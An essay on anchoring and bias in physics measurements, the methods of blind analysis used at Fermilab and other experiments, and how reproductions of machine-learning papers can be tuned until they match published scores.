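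Tests of this kind often use chi-squared. To calculate it, the investigator divides each result's distance from an assumed value by the result's stated uncertainty, squares the answer and adds up the squares. If the assumed value and the uncertainties are right, each result contributes 1 on average, so the total should be close to the number of results, or slightly lower if the investigator estimated the assumed value from the same results. This expected total is called the degrees of freedom. A much larger total means that the stated uncertainties are too small or the assumed value is wrong. A much smaller total means that the results agree more closely than their uncertainties predict.

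Small totals are easy to overinterpret. Klein and Roodman mention two that physicists often cite as possible evidence of bias. Measurements of the average lifetime of B mesons gave 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom, and a total that low would occur by chance about 1 time in 60. Data on neutrinos from the Sun gave 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom, which would happen about 1 time in 5 and so needs no explanation.

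### Earlier averages and final values

Klein and Roodman's own test is better because it compares the same measurements with two values. They took individual measurements of four quantities from particle physics: the lifetimes of the neutron and the short-lived kaon, the mass of the Lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. For each measurement, they found the published average at the time, which excluded the new result. They then checked whether the measurements lay closer to those averages or to the values accepted in 2004.

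The new measurements agreed better with the earlier averages than with the final values. Chi-squared was 131.2 around the earlier averages, for 83 degrees of freedom, and 249.7 around the final values, for about 82. Honest and independent measurements would scatter around the true value, so they should have agreed better with the final values, which estimate it more accurately. Something therefore linked the new measurements to the older ones.

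Both totals are also well above 83. If the stated margins were right, the chance of a total of at least 131.2 around the earlier averages would be less than 1 in 1,000. So the physicists stated margins that were too narrow, and their results also stayed closer to their predecessors' than to the truth. Narrow margins alone would explain why both totals are large, but not why the second is almost twice the first.

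Anchoring is one possible link between the measurements. Klein and Roodman give two others. The experimenters may have shared techniques that had an unnoticed systematic error, or they may all have lacked a correction that physicists worked out years later. Klein and Roodman also admit that they selected the four quantities themselves, that the effect is not striking, and that they cannot tell conclusively whether bias influenced the measurements.

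They did avoid the easy mistake of treating the Particle Data Group's history graphs as evidence of anchoring. Klein and Roodman point out that these graphs show published averages, not separate measurements, and that each average usually includes results from the one before. Such a series can drift gradually without any bias. If the first of several equally good measurements is wrong by 0.61 per cent and the others are right on average, the running average is wrong by 0.61, then 0.31, 0.20 and 0.15 per cent. On a graph, this looks much like the drift that anchoring would produce. BenZvi observes that some of the Particle Data Group's graphs look like an exponential decay towards the modern value, and he presents them as a bandwagon effect.

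### The distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud

Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, makes a stronger claim about a more recent case, the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud. Astronomers use the distance to this small, nearby galaxy to work out the distances of other galaxies. They express it on a logarithmic scale called the distance modulus. A modulus of 18.50 corresponds to about 163,000 light years, and adding 0.1 increases the distance by about 5 per cent.

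Before 2001, published values for the distance modulus of the Large Magellanic Cloud ran from roughly 18.1 to 18.8, much wider than their stated uncertainties. In 2001, the Hubble Space Telescope Key Project reviewed the earlier work and adopted 18.50 ± 0.10. Astronomers widely accepted this figure, and the disagreement largely disappeared. Of 84 papers from 1997 to 2000, 46 per cent gave values within 0.1 of 18.50, compared with all but one of the 31 papers dated after 2002.

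Those 31 results were closer to 18.50 than expected from their stated uncertainties. About 12 of them should have been within half a stated uncertainty of it, but 21 were. Schaefer tested the whole pattern with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of results within each distance of 18.50 and the share that the bell curve predicts. The gap was largest at 0.59 stated uncertainties, where the predicted share was 44 per cent and the actual share was 77 per cent. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 0.0023.

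Schaefer considered whether the authors had stated margins twice as wide as necessary. He thought this unlikely, because astronomers using the same methods had understated their errors only a few years earlier, and many of the new papers mentioned systematic errors that their margins left out. The scatter of the values themselves also fell, from at least 0.13 in the late 1990s to at most 0.06 from 2003 onwards, which wider margins could not have caused.

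To check whether better data or methods had reduced the scatter, Schaefer used the Small Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy whose distance astronomers measure in much the same ways, but for which the Key Project had not recommended a value. Such improvements should have brought its results closer together too. For the Large Cloud, the median deviation from the target fell from 1.24 stated uncertainties before the transition to 0.43 after it. For the Small Cloud, the median deviation from the average value was 1.0 before and 1.2 after.

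This is a clever control, but it relies on only five measurements of the Small Cloud made after 2002. The scatter of those results also fell from 0.21 to 0.11, so some real improvement in methods probably contributed.

Schaefer's choice of test and dates makes the probability of 0.0023 less convincing. He first calculated chi-squared for the 31 results and got 20.3, which was surprising only at the level of two standard deviations. He then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, because a few outlying results can keep chi-squared from detecting a cluster. This is a sound reason, but he gave it after calculating a weaker result. He also began his sample in 2003, after finding from the same data that the change had occurred around 2002. Five of the twelve results dated 2002 in his table lie more than 1.5 stated uncertainties from 18.50, and including them would have weakened the pattern. He could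 reasonably expect a delay while astronomers did new research and published it, but the probability does not account for his freedom to choose the starting date.

The other weak point is the assumption that the papers are independent. Schaefer looked for overlaps among them and concluded that 29 of the 31 were completely independent. He looked most closely at the 13 that used Cepheids, stars whose period of variation in brightness reveals their true luminosity. He found that two of these papers had adopted the same published relation between period and brightness, and that another had taken its calibration from a third group's distances. Even papers that use different stars and data can share assumptions about dust or the chemical make-up of stars, and an error in such an assumption would move their results together.

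Schaefer favours the bandwagon explanation. He suggests that astronomers whose values disagreed with 18.50 chose other reasonable inputs, delayed publication while they looked for flaws, or met tougher referees. Withholding results would not by itself explain the clustering. If nobody had published a value more than one stated uncertainty from 18.50, 56 per cent of the remaining values should have been within half an uncertainty, but he found 68 per cent. With 31 results, that difference could easily be chance.

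Schaefer cites Feynman's story about Millikan as one precedent, but the published electron charges do not support it. Better evidence of anchoring is that measured distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud changed after a single well-publicised recommendation. The case is stronger here than for Klein and Roodman's four quantities, but shared assumptions could still partly explain why the distances cluster.

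The cluster also made the distance look better known than it was. In 2004, David Alves averaged 14 recent results and got 18.50 ± 0.02. All 14 had 18.50 within their stated uncertainties, although about four or five should have missed it. Schaefer advised astronomers to keep the Key Project's margin of 0.10. If those results had been drawn towards the Key Project's value, averaging them would count that value again and add little new information.

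### Forty-one thousand measurements

Bailey, a physicist at Toronto, avoided choosing a few suspicious cases by collecting about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. They came from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

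Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results and *u*₁ and *u*₂ their stated uncertainties. The calculation doesn't require the true value. The table shows the percentage of pairs that differed by more than a given number of combined uncertainties. It also includes a small extra set of physical constants.

| Measurements | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
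| Nuclear physics | 38 | 16 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Particle physics | 41 | 16 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Medicine | 47 | 18 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Physical constants | 42 | 22 | 14 | 7.8 |
| Expected from the bell curve | 32 | 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.00006 |

Every group had far too many large disagreements. Physicists were not much better than medical researchers at judging their own errors. Large disagreements were more common among the constants, which physicists measure with special care, than among particle properties in general. Much of the disagreement among the constants came from measurements of the strength of gravity, which are notoriously inconsistent.

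Bailey then looked at how agreement varied with the time between two measurements. In physics, pairs published close together agreed better than pairs published many years apart. Medicine showed no such pattern. Bailey calls the physics pattern a bandwagon effect and concludes that either expectations or common methods must have biased the results.

The contrast with medicine fits shared methods better than anchoring. By Bailey's figures, the uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years as the technology improves, so two measurements made close together in time are likely to use similar equipment. Methods in medicine change less, and precision depends mainly on the number of patients, so two trials from the same year needn't have more in common than two trials ten years apart. A general human tendency to follow earlier results should have appeared in medicine too,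 though it might be weaker there because a medical trial rarely has a precise published number to match.

Bailey's comparisons between laboratories come closest to showing what happens without a target value. An organiser sends the same sample or standard to several laboratories, none of which knows the expected answer or the others' results. The laboratories disagreed by more than five combined uncertainties in 12 per cent of pairs, about four or five times as often as nuclear and particle physicists did. Bailey thinks the physics data would probably also show more large disagreements if the effect of expectations were removed.

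Some of this difference must come from the correction of real mistakes. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram, which Bailey describes as an apparently obvious mistake. Staff who knew roughly what to expect would have checked such a number before sending it in. Physicists also search harder for errors when a result conflicts with everything they know. They were right to do so with Bailey's example, an early claim that neutrinos travel faster than light, which had strong statistical support but did not survive to publication.

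Laboratories that don't know the answer in advance do not always disagree widely. Bailey looked separately at the six national laboratories that had taken part most often in comparisons of physical standards such as length, mass and voltage. Their results followed the bell curve fairly closely, although they had no target value. When the same six laboratories measured quantities such as the mercury in salmon or the chromium in steel, large disagreements were common again. The difficulty of the measurement therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the laboratories know the answer.

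## Hiding the answer during analysis

The laboratories in Bailey's comparisons had no target value because the organisers kept it from them. That is rarely possible for physicists measuring a constant, who have usually read what others found, but they can hide their own result instead. In a blind analysis, they complete all their choices of analysis before they can see the number those choices give. They may know the target value to nine figures, but they can't tell whether a correction has moved them towards it. (Researchers who mask the result tables in a paper before giving it to an AI agent do the reverse and hide the target.)

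### Dunnington's angle

Frank Dunnington took this precaution in the experiment behind his 1932 warning about biased corrections. He was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, for which physicists had two competing values, one from the spectra of atoms and the other from bending beams of free electrons. A Caltech thesis by Campbell (1931) reports that the gap led Raymond Birge to suggest that both were right, and that electrons in atoms have a different ratio from free ones. Kirchner announced a free-electron value of 1.770 in 1929 and later revised it to 1.7602 ± 0.0025, in units of 10⁷ electromagnetic units per gram.

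In Dunnington's apparatus, the calculated ratio was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. As Roodman recounts in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Dunnington asked his machinist to choose an angle around 340 degrees. Dunnington did not measure the angle accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

An error of one degree in 340 changes the ratio by 0.3 per cent, and Kirchner's two figures differ by nearly 0.6 per cent. Dunnington therefore had to be unsure of the angle by a degree or two so that he couldn't tell which figure his result was approaching. If he had known that the angle was within a tenth of a degree of 340, he could have calculated the ratio to within 0.03 per cent.

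### Fairbank's spheres

In the early 1980s, William Fairbank's group used a modern version of Millikan's experiment to look for free quarks. Quarks carry charges of one third or two thirds of the electron's, but physicists believe they never occur alone. The group levitated small niobium spheres in a magnetic field and measured the charge on each. Jeng gives three of the results, in units of the electron's charge: −0.343 ± 0.011, 0.001 ± 0.033 and +0.328 ± 0.007. Each is within its stated uncertainty of −⅓, 0 or +⅓.

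Other experimenters found no free quarks. Because the calculation that turned the raw data into charges was complicated, some physicists suspected that the group's expectations had influenced it. Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, credits the physicist Luis Alvarez with the idea of adding secret random numbers to the data and removing them only when the analysis was complete. The group did this and got charges of +0.189 ± 0.02 and +0.253 ± 0.02. Neither matches the charge of a quark, since they are about seven and four stated uncertainties below one third.

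This looks like strong evidence that knowing the expected answer had shaped the earlier results, but the accounts differ on which data the group used. Jeng writes that the group added the offset to its original data, while Oser writes that it used a new set. If the data were the same, the analysis must have produced the fractional charges, but with new data, something about the spheres or the apparatus may also have changed.

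The blind values are also nine and thirteen stated uncertainties away from zero, the nearest whole charge. Since no theory predicted such charges, the most likely explanation is a systematic error that the group had not found. Blinding prevented anyone from adjusting the analysis until the results matched a quark's charge, though it did not remove the error itself.

### Hidden regions and hidden numbers

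Particle physicists began using blind analysis regularly around 1990. An early example was E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that looked for a neutral kaon decaying into a muon and an electron. Standard theory gave no reason to expect such decays, and the experiment could have detected one in 10¹¹ kaon decays. On a plot of two measured quantities, genuine decays would fall inside a small box.

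With so few events, a physicist who could see the plot might draw the box to avoid an awkward point. They might also inspect an event inside the box and find a reason to reject it, since almost every event has something unusual about it. The E791 team therefore did not look inside the box until it had fixed its selection rules and its estimate of the background. Roodman adds that physicists usually hide a region somewhat larger than the final box, so that they can also choose its edges without seeing what lies near them.

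Small choices in an analysis can produce a false signal. Oser describes an imaginary student with 2,500 events and ten selection rules, each of which should remove about a tenth of the background. The student can't tell from simulations whether to set each rule's limit at 0.88, 0.92 or somewhere between, so he picks the value that gives the strongest signal. On 1,000 sets of fake data with no signal, this procedure raised the chance of an excess of three standard deviations from 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, although every limit was defensible.

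Physicists can use a hidden box only if they know where the signal would be. This rules it out in searches for a new particle of unknown mass, which Roodman thinks may be the most vulnerable to bias. One alternative is to develop the analysis on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. Oser gives the example of a group that thought it had discovered a new particle in heavy-ion collisions. The signal disappeared when the group divided a new set of data this way.

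To measure a constant, physicists usually hide the number itself. KTeV, an experiment on CP violation in kaons, was measuring a quantity called ε′/ε. Its fitting program displayed

hidden value = *s* × (ε′/ε) + *C*,

where *C* was a secret random constant and *s* was secretly either 1 or −1. The team could see how much a correction changed the result, but not whether it raised or lowered it. It removed the disguise a week before announcing the value. The hidden sign is less secure than the hidden constant. An analyst who knows on physical grounds that one correction must raise the answer can work out *s* by watching which way the displayed number moves.

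A graph can reveal a result even when the analysis program hides it. The BABAR experiment compared the decays of B mesons and their antiparticles, and the team expected a difference that anyone could see by plotting the two sets of decays against time. To hide it, the team reversed one of the curves and shifted the zero of the time axis. They also stopped people from drawing the fitted curve over the data, because the smooth line would have made the difference visible again.

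A constant offset also doesn't work when the answer is a number of events that anyone can count. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that solar neutrinos had knocked loose. Passing muons also knock neutrons loose, and physicists normally discard those neutrons. For the blind analysis, they left an unknown number of the muon-produced neutrons in the data and removed an unknown fraction of the genuine events.

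Experimenters can also build the offset into their apparatus, as Dunnington did. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a password-protected program that adds up to 8 kilohertz, in either direction, to the frequency of a microwave generator and hides the generator's display. The physicists measure two frequencies of muonium, which is a positive muon with an electron bound to it. Each frequency has its own offset, because a shared one would cancel when they subtract one frequency from the other to calculate the strength of the muon's magnetism.

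None of these methods protects against faulty apparatus or an error in a number taken from another source. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding guards only against the experimenter's influence on the result, and that physicists must still look for every other systematic error.

### The clock at Fermilab

The Muon *g*−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, hid the answer from its analysts through both the apparatus and the software. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and both act as tiny magnets. Physicists describe the muon's magnetic strength with a number, *g*. The simplest theory gives *g* = 2, but short-lived "virtual" particles around the muon raise it by about 0.1 per cent. The experiment measured this excess as *a* = (*g* − 2)/2.

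Its physicists could have been drawn towards either of two values, an earlier measurement at Brookhaven or the theoretical prediction. The two differed by 2.4 parts per million, which might have been a sign of undiscovered particles.

The muons travel round a ring in a magnetic field. The direction of their magnetism turns slightly faster than their direction of travel, so the angle between the two keeps changing. The number of high-energy positrons from their decay rises and falls with this angle, about 229,077 times a second. The team divides this frequency by the frequency at which the magnetism of protons turns in the same field, which measures the field's strength, and calculates *a* from the ratio.

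The clock used to measure the muon frequency with the positron detectors would normally have run at 40 megahertz, but physicists outside the collaboration set it to a secret frequency. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 megahertz. If the true setting was 39.998, an analyst who assumed 40 would make every time interval too short by 50 parts per million and get a muon frequency of about 229,088 hertz instead of 229,077. This error of 11 hertz is about twenty times the disagreement with theory, which corresponds to half a hertz.

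*Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that the clock's crate was covered and locked, and that independent Fermilab scientists checked it every week. A second secret clock let the collaboration monitor the first one's stability without learning its frequency. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the setting. They were presumably Greg Bock and Joe Lykken, whom *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) thanks for setting and monitoring the clock. The 2025 paper on the final result also thanks Rick Ford.

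A hidden clock frequency is harder to bypass than an offset in a program. Anyone who can edit a fitting program can delete the line that adds the offset. The Fermilab data themselves, however, had the wrong time scale, so no program could recover the answer from the positron data without the clock's frequency.

Even with the clock hidden, the first analysis group to finish would have given the others a value to aim for, so each group added its own software offset. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that a program converted a secret phrase into a shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. The same phrase always gave the same shift, so a group could compare its own results from day to day but not with another group's.

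The collaboration removed these layers in stages, as Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. Once the five groups had completed and reviewed their work, they switched to a common secret offset and compared results. They found minor problems in two of the seven analyses used in the final average, and fixing them changed those results by a few parts per billion.

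This comparison could have led the analysts to search harder for errors when results disagreed than when they agreed. But changes of a few parts per billion are much smaller than the random uncertainty of 114 parts per billion, and the true value was still hidden.

The collaboration then froze the whole calculation, including corrections for the behaviour of the muon beam and the magnetic field. These corrections shifted the ratio by 572 parts per billion in total, about four times the stated uncertainty of the new data. They were large enough that physicists who could see the answer while working them out could have steered it considerably.

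The collaboration required a unanimous decision before revealing the clock frequency. Lusiani (2025) dates the final unblinding meeting to 20 May 2025. The true frequency enters the calculation as a single factor, which Price (2025), in *Muon g-2 experiment*, calls the "unblinding conversion factor". All six years of data gave *a* = 0.001165920705, with a stated uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The new data agreed well with the experiment's earlier results.

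The theoretical prediction, however, had changed. The 2020 prediction was about 5.8 combined uncertainties below the new experimental average, while the 2025 revision agrees with it. Almost all of the change came from replacing an estimate based on particle collisions with one calculated from the theory of the strong force. Theorists had a reason to leave out the collision data, because a new measurement had worsened the disagreement within those data. But the experimental value was public while they worked, and the locked clock did not protect them from being drawn towards it.

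*Muon g-2* (2024) describes a blinding scheme for physicists who calculate the prediction from collision data. One person chooses five secret numbers, and a program uses them to generate a different offset for each kind of collision. Removing the first layer of blinding leaves one offset common to all the collision data, so the analysts can compare the kinds with one another while the total stays hidden.

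### Is blinding necessary?

Critics of blinding argue that, historically, large shifts in accepted values came with new techniques. If so, the older results probably shared faults of method that blinding would not have exposed. The history of the electron charge supports this. An oil-drop experimenter in the 1920s who hid the distance between the plates until the end of the analysis, but used Millikan's value for the viscosity of air, would still have got a charge close to Millikan's.

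Samuel Barnett's value for the electron's gyromagnetic ratio fell from at least 2.0 to at most 1.4 after he heard of Einstein and de Haas's result. If his calculation had included a scale factor hidden from him, he could not have seen which corrections brought his value closer to theirs.

In other cases, the two explanations can't be separated. In the 1980s, several experiments reported gamma rays from the object Cygnus X-3, typically with an excess of three or four standard deviations. Later experiments used blind analyses and found nothing. Oser suggests that the earlier physicists may have kept adjusting their analyses until they found a signal. But the later detectors were also far more sensitive, and could have exposed a false signal without blinding.

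The critics' other main argument is that blinding can hinder the search for systematic errors, because a strange result is often the first sign of one. For example, physicists proposed tarnish on the walls of Bol's cavity as a source of error because his value for the speed of light was 3 km/s lower than the others. The proposal for blinding the muon prediction concedes part of this point, since analysts would not see the full effect of a new data set or a change of method until they removed the offsets.

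In reply, Oser advises physicists to list every check they would make if the answer turned out to be absurd, and to make all of them before looking at the answer. A result that agrees with expectations then gets the same scrutiny as one that doesn't. But the list can't cover a fault that nobody thought of, and a surprising answer may still be the only clue to such a fault.

Roodman goes further and says that agreement with earlier measurements contains no real information about whether an analysis is internally correct. That is too strong, since a laboratory whose result is a thousand times larger than everyone else's has probably made a mistake. But agreement is a poor reason to stop checking, because two errors can cancel.

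Klein and Roodman take seriously the worry that physicists will miss something unexpected if they can't explore their data. They quote a well-known physicist who was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had reported that at most about one pion in a million decayed in this way, so his group concentrated on reducing the background. When he heard that physicists at CERN had seen the decay at a hundred times that rate, he changed one setting and immediately found the signal, which he said "could have been seen on the first day."

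Klein and Roodman answer that full access to part of the data would have revealed such a large signal. The story is also an odd argument against blinding, because the group had relied on a wrong published limit when deciding where to look.

Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports complaints that blind analyses are harder to design, take longer and make people spend time on fake data. Klein and Roodman found that in their examples the delay came only from people checking their work more carefully before they looked at the result.

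Some physicists would rather rely on several independent analyses than hide the answer. Independent analyses are good at finding mistakes, but if the first group is wrong, the second may stop looking for errors as soon as it gets the same answer. For this reason, the Fermilab collaboration used separate groups and gave each its own offset.

Direct evidence that blinding changes results comes mostly from outside physics. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that studies without blinding tended to report larger effects and more significant results. Researchers who use blinding may be more careful in other ways, so blinding may not account for the whole difference. The researchers in these studies also often judged things by eye, which leaves more room for expectation than counting positrons does.

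Blinding also makes agreement with an expected value more convincing. In *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta*, Gaponenko (2005) reported the first blind measurement of delta, a number that describes how muons decay. Standard theory predicts exactly 0.75, and he got 0.7496 with an uncertainty of about 0.0013. If the analysis had not been blind, a reader might suspect that the team had stopped checking for errors once its result was close to 0.75.

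### Errors found after the answer is known

A blind analysis can still give a wrong answer. Physicists may open a hidden box and find it full of background events they had forgotten, or remove an offset and get a physically impossible number. Oser says they need not publish a result they know is wrong, but they should report the blind answer, explain the mistake and give the corrected answer, saying that it is no longer blind.

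Once the answer is visible, researchers may again search harder for errors when a result looks wrong than when it looks right. Oser therefore recommends writing down in advance which checks will follow the unblinding and what the team will do about the results, so that the team applies the same checks to a plausible answer as to an absurd one.

The Fermilab collaboration had to correct results it had already published. While preparing the final measurement, it found that it had underestimated the effect of small changes in the detectors' sensitivity and had not fully understood a brief magnetic disturbance from the magnets that steer muons into orbit. It also found a sign error in one part of a correction. These faults had gone undetected despite blind analysis, separate groups and internal review. Correcting them shifted the result published in 2021 by 50 parts per billion and the one published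 in 2023 by 98 parts per billion, about half the uncertainty stated in 2023.

All three corrections had the same sign, which would happen by chance one time in four. The collaboration worked them out independently and settled them before it revealed the final data set, so nobody could choose them to make the old results match the new one. But the physicists already knew the old results, so the corrected versions are no longer strictly blind. The new data, which make up 69 per cent of the total, do not have this weakness.

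## How a computational reproduction can be tuned to match

Someone who reproduces a machine-learning paper usually knows the published number and sees their own result after every run. They also have to make choices that the paper doesn't specify, and they can tune the reproduction by changing those choices until their result matches the published one. Each choice can be reasonable on its own, so a reader who checks the final code may find nothing wrong with it.

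### Seven open choices

Suppose a paper trains a small language model to answer factual questions and reports 84.0 per cent correct on a test of 1,000 questions. A reproducer follows the paper, makes sensible guesses about the details it leaves out, and gets 81.1 per cent. The table shows how changing only one of those guesses affects the reproducer's score.

| Open choice | First guess | Reasonable alternative | New result | Change |
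|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (sets the model's starting numbers and the order of the training data) | 1 | 2 | 81.7 | +0.6 |
| Learning rate (how much each training step alters the model) | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 80.3 | −0.8 |
| Training length | 3 passes through the data | 4 passes | 81.8 | +0.7 |
| Saved version of the model | The last one | The best one on separate practice questions | 81.6 | +0.5 |
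| Data filtering | Keep every test question | Drop 20 with disputed answers | 82.0 | +0.9 |
| Prompt wording | The question alone | The question plus a request to explain | 80.2 | −0.9 |
| Version of the metric | Answers must match exactly | Ignore capitals and "the" | 81.9 | +0.8 |

Two of these changes don't alter the model's answers. The model got only 7 of the 20 disputed questions right, so dropping them leaves 804 correct out of 980, or 82.0 per cent. The looser metric accepts 8 more answers, which raises the score to 819 out of 1,000.

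Seven choices with two options each give 128 possible set-ups. If the effects of the choices simply add up, the 128 results average 82.0 and have a standard deviation of 1.0. If the true value is 82.0, the published 84.0 is two standard deviations too high. With a tolerance of half a point, any result from 83.5 to 84.5 counts as a match, and 8 of the 128 set-ups give one.

A reproducer who goes down the table and keeps each change that brings the result closer to 84.0 soon finds one of the eight matching set-ups. The new seed gives 81.7. The new learning rate lowers this to 80.9, so the reproducer undoes it. Longer training gives 82.4, and the other saved version gives 82.9. The filtered test gives 83.8, a match on the sixth run. The reproducer stops there without trying the other prompt or metric, much as a physicist in an asymmetric error search stops once the number looks right. Trying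 the changes in a different order would still produce a match within seven runs. The same table also contains eight set-ups that would match a published value of 80.0.

Real papers leave similar gaps. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that did not say how to combine four distances into one score. Adding them gives 60, while averaging them gives 15. Another paper states a learning rate of 0.0001, but its released code uses 0.001. An automated search of the papers in the study recorded 238 contradictions between text and code, though nobody checked these by hand or measured how much each one changed the results.

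### How far real scores move

Researchers knew well before 2025 that random seeds matter. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) credits Reimers and Gurevych with showing that the choice of seed can change the results of systems that label the words in a sentence. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an older analysis in which 14 per cent of reproduced scores exactly matched the originals and 59 per cent were worse. The original authors may have reported their luckier runs, or the reproducers may have been less skilled with the methods.

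Later work found the same sensitivity in language models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on mathematics problems. One test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed used to generate the answers moved scores on this test by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, also moved scores by up to 15 points, even after averaging over seeds. The same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. One model scored 22.2 per cent with one evaluation program and 17.7 per cent with another.

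Those seeds affected only the test, but a training seed changes the model itself, and its effect varies widely. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) trained models with five seeds on standard language tasks. Accuracy on the least stable task had a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the 3.4-point margin due to the limited number of test questions. But *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a model whose perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 13.85 with a standard deviation of only 0.046 across five seeds, or a third of one per cent. With so little variation, trying more seeds would hardly help anyone reach a target 5 per cent away.

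### Counting the tries

The chance of matching a wrong number by luck depends on how many set-ups the reproducer tries. Suppose that defensible set-ups give results spread normally around the true value, that the target is two standard deviations too high, and that the tolerance is half a standard deviation, as in the invented paper. A try then matches if it falls between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of the bell curve below *z*, the probability is

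*p* = Φ(2.5) − Φ(1.5) = 0.994 − 0.933 = 0.061.

If each try independently matches with probability *p*, the probability of at least one match in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the target is correct, a try matches if it falls within half a standard deviation of the true value, so *p* is 0.38.

| Tries | Chance of matching the wrong target | Chance of matching a correct target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
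| 1 | 0.061 | 0.38 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | Almost 1 | 1.05 |

The last column shows how strongly a match favours the correct target over the wrong one. A reader who starts by thinking the two equally likely should be about 86 per cent confident in the target after a match on a single try. If the reproducer was prepared to make up to fifty tries and reports only that one matched, the reader should be 51 per cent confident, so the match provides almost no evidence.

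The failed tries contain the missing information. If the reproducer reports which try was the first to match, the ratio is 6.3 for a match on the first try and falls by about a third with each failure before the match. A first match on the sixth try or later is evidence against the target, and one on the tenth favours the target being wrong by about 7 to 1. Averaging all the results gives stronger evidence. The mean of ten tries has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single try, so the wrong target lies more than six of these smaller standard deviations from it. The same ten runs that give a tuner nearly an even chance of matching a wrong published number are therefore enough, when averaged, to show that the number is wrong.

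Some rules for reproductions address this more fully than others. A set of integrity rules printed by Falck and colleagues forbids choosing seeds, data splits, training lengths or stopping points after seeing results, and requires the reproducer to disclose any tuning. Salunkhe and colleagues used a grading scale that gives a match up to 10 points if the agent fixed the seed or averaged several runs, and up to 9 if it reported a single run without a fixed seed. Other people can repeat a run with a fixed seed, but they can't tell from it how many other seeds the agent tried first.

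### When tries are not independent

Real tries share most of their choices. Wang and colleagues write the result of a reproduction as

*Y* = μ + *D* + ε,

where μ is the average result of faithful runs, *D* is the systematic error that comes from departing from the described experiment, and ε is the random error. If a reproducer misreads the definition of the metric and then tries fifty seeds, all fifty results contain the same *D*, so their average could not show that the target was wrong.

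Suppose half of the variance in the calculation above comes from choices that the reproducer makes once and keeps for every try. The chance of matching the wrong target then falls from 0.46 to 0.30 for ten tries, and from 0.96 to 0.54 for fifty. Repetition helps less because a reproducer whose fixed choices put the results far from the target will keep missing it. A match within fifty tries now favours a correct target by 1.8 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

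Deliberate tuning, by contrast, reaches a match in fewer runs. The reproducer who went down the table also made runs that shared most of their choices, but kept the changes that helped. They needed six runs, whereas picking set-ups at random would have taken 16 on average. The number of runs is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly a match supports the published result, and a reader also needs to know how the reproducer chose the set-up for each run.

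### What human reproducers have done

*ReproBridge* shows how often published numbers can be reproduced when the rules forbid tuning. For each number, five people worked on separate servers from the same released code. They had to choose any unstated seeds and numbers of repetitions before looking at their scores, and they could not adjust the procedure or repeat valid runs until the result approached the published one. They could still see the published score, so the work was not blind.

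The reproducers completed the experiments behind 1,212 numbers from 36 recent papers. The published score was compatible with their results for 1,029 of these and incompatible for 183, or 15 per cent. But Wang and colleagues used a generous test, counting a score as compatible if it fell within about three standard deviations of the five reproducers' average, or within 1 per cent of the average if that was wider. If five reproductions of the invented paper averaged 82.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the range would run from 79 to 85 and the wrong value of 84.0 would pass. The share of published numbers off by two standard deviations could therefore be higher than 15 per cent.

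The same data show how much freedom someone would have to tune a reproduction. The five people had followed the same description and their set-ups had passed a cross-check, yet for 307 of the 1,029 compatible numbers, the highest and lowest of their five results differed by more than 10 per cent of the published score.

Researchers sometimes reproduce a paper's result only by departing from the analysis it describes. In *The Reproducibility of Statistical Results in Psychological Research*, Artner, Verliefde and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce 232 statistical claims from the original raw data. They succeeded with 163, but 18 of these required such a departure.

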